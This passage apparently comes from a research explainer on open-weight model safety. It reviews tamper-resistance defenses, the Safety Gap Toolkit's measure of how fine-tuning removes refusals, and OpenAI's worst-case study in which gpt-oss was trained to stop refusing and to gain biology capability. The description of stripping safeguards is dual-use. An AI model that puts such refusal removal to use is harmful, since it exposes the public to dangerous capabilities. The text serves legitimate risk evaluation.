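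The other differences between defenses are too small to interpret. The model with latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and the one with representation rerouting scored 0.297. The undefended model, which was Llama-3.1 rather than Llama-3, scored 0.316. Changing the batch size from 8 to 4 shifted the undefended model's score by 0.022, which is more than the gap between it and either defended model. Each test used only 100 questions per benchmark.

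The integral also depends on both tamper resistance and how much a model knew before the attack. A model that never learned much hazardous biology scores well on safety throughout, even without a defense. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini ranked first, at 0.358, without any tamper-resistance training, and Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest its largely synthetic training data may be the reason. Because they used one learning rate rather than searching over several, the integral describes a typical attack rather than the worst one. An attacker can save the model at every step and keep the best copy, so a delay only helps if it lasts longer than the attacker can train.

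### Estimating the worst case before release

If no defense reliably withstands an attacker with the weights, a developer can assume that the safeguards will fail and measure what the model could then do. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate this by multiplying how often a model complies with dangerous requests by its accuracy on WMDP. A model with 70% accuracy that complies 5% of the time scores 0.035. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 95% without affecting accuracy, the score rises to 0.665. The difference, 0.63, is the safety gap.

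Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples created a gap between the original and fine-tuned models. The gap widened with model size, as one would expect if larger models have more dangerous knowledge that they normally refuse to share. At the time, they found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed.

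Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it through further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialized data and millions of dollars to spend on GPUs, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools on gpt-oss-120b, first to remove its refusals and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

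The additional training easily cut the refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the additional training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would not have revealed this ability.

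Wallace and colleagues then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with existing models. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but usually by a small margin. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

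The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the others in the same way. But they acknowledge that better data, tools or additional pretraining might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than they estimated. They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, since each release in a series could add a little risk until the total reaches a dangerous level.

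The study also gives reason for caution about filtering. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous content and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Yet after gpt-oss and o4-mini were both trained to stop refusing requests, they did about equally well on biology tests, even though o4-mini's biology data had not been reduced. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the success of filtering may depend on how developers implement it, though they note that developers often don't report how much data they removed.

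A worst-case estimate doesn't make a model safer. It can justify a release only while the fine-tuned model remains below the level the developer considers dangerous, and Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually exceed it. They suggest that continuing to release models safely will probably require ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning, and cite TAR and Booster as examples.

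Open-weight models have become much stronger since then. Moonshot claims that its Kimi K3 outperforms some leading closed models on certain tasks, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Casper and colleagues found that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model with reported tests of this kind, but their examples came mostly from 2025, so their finding does not settle whether the developers of newer models have run such tests.
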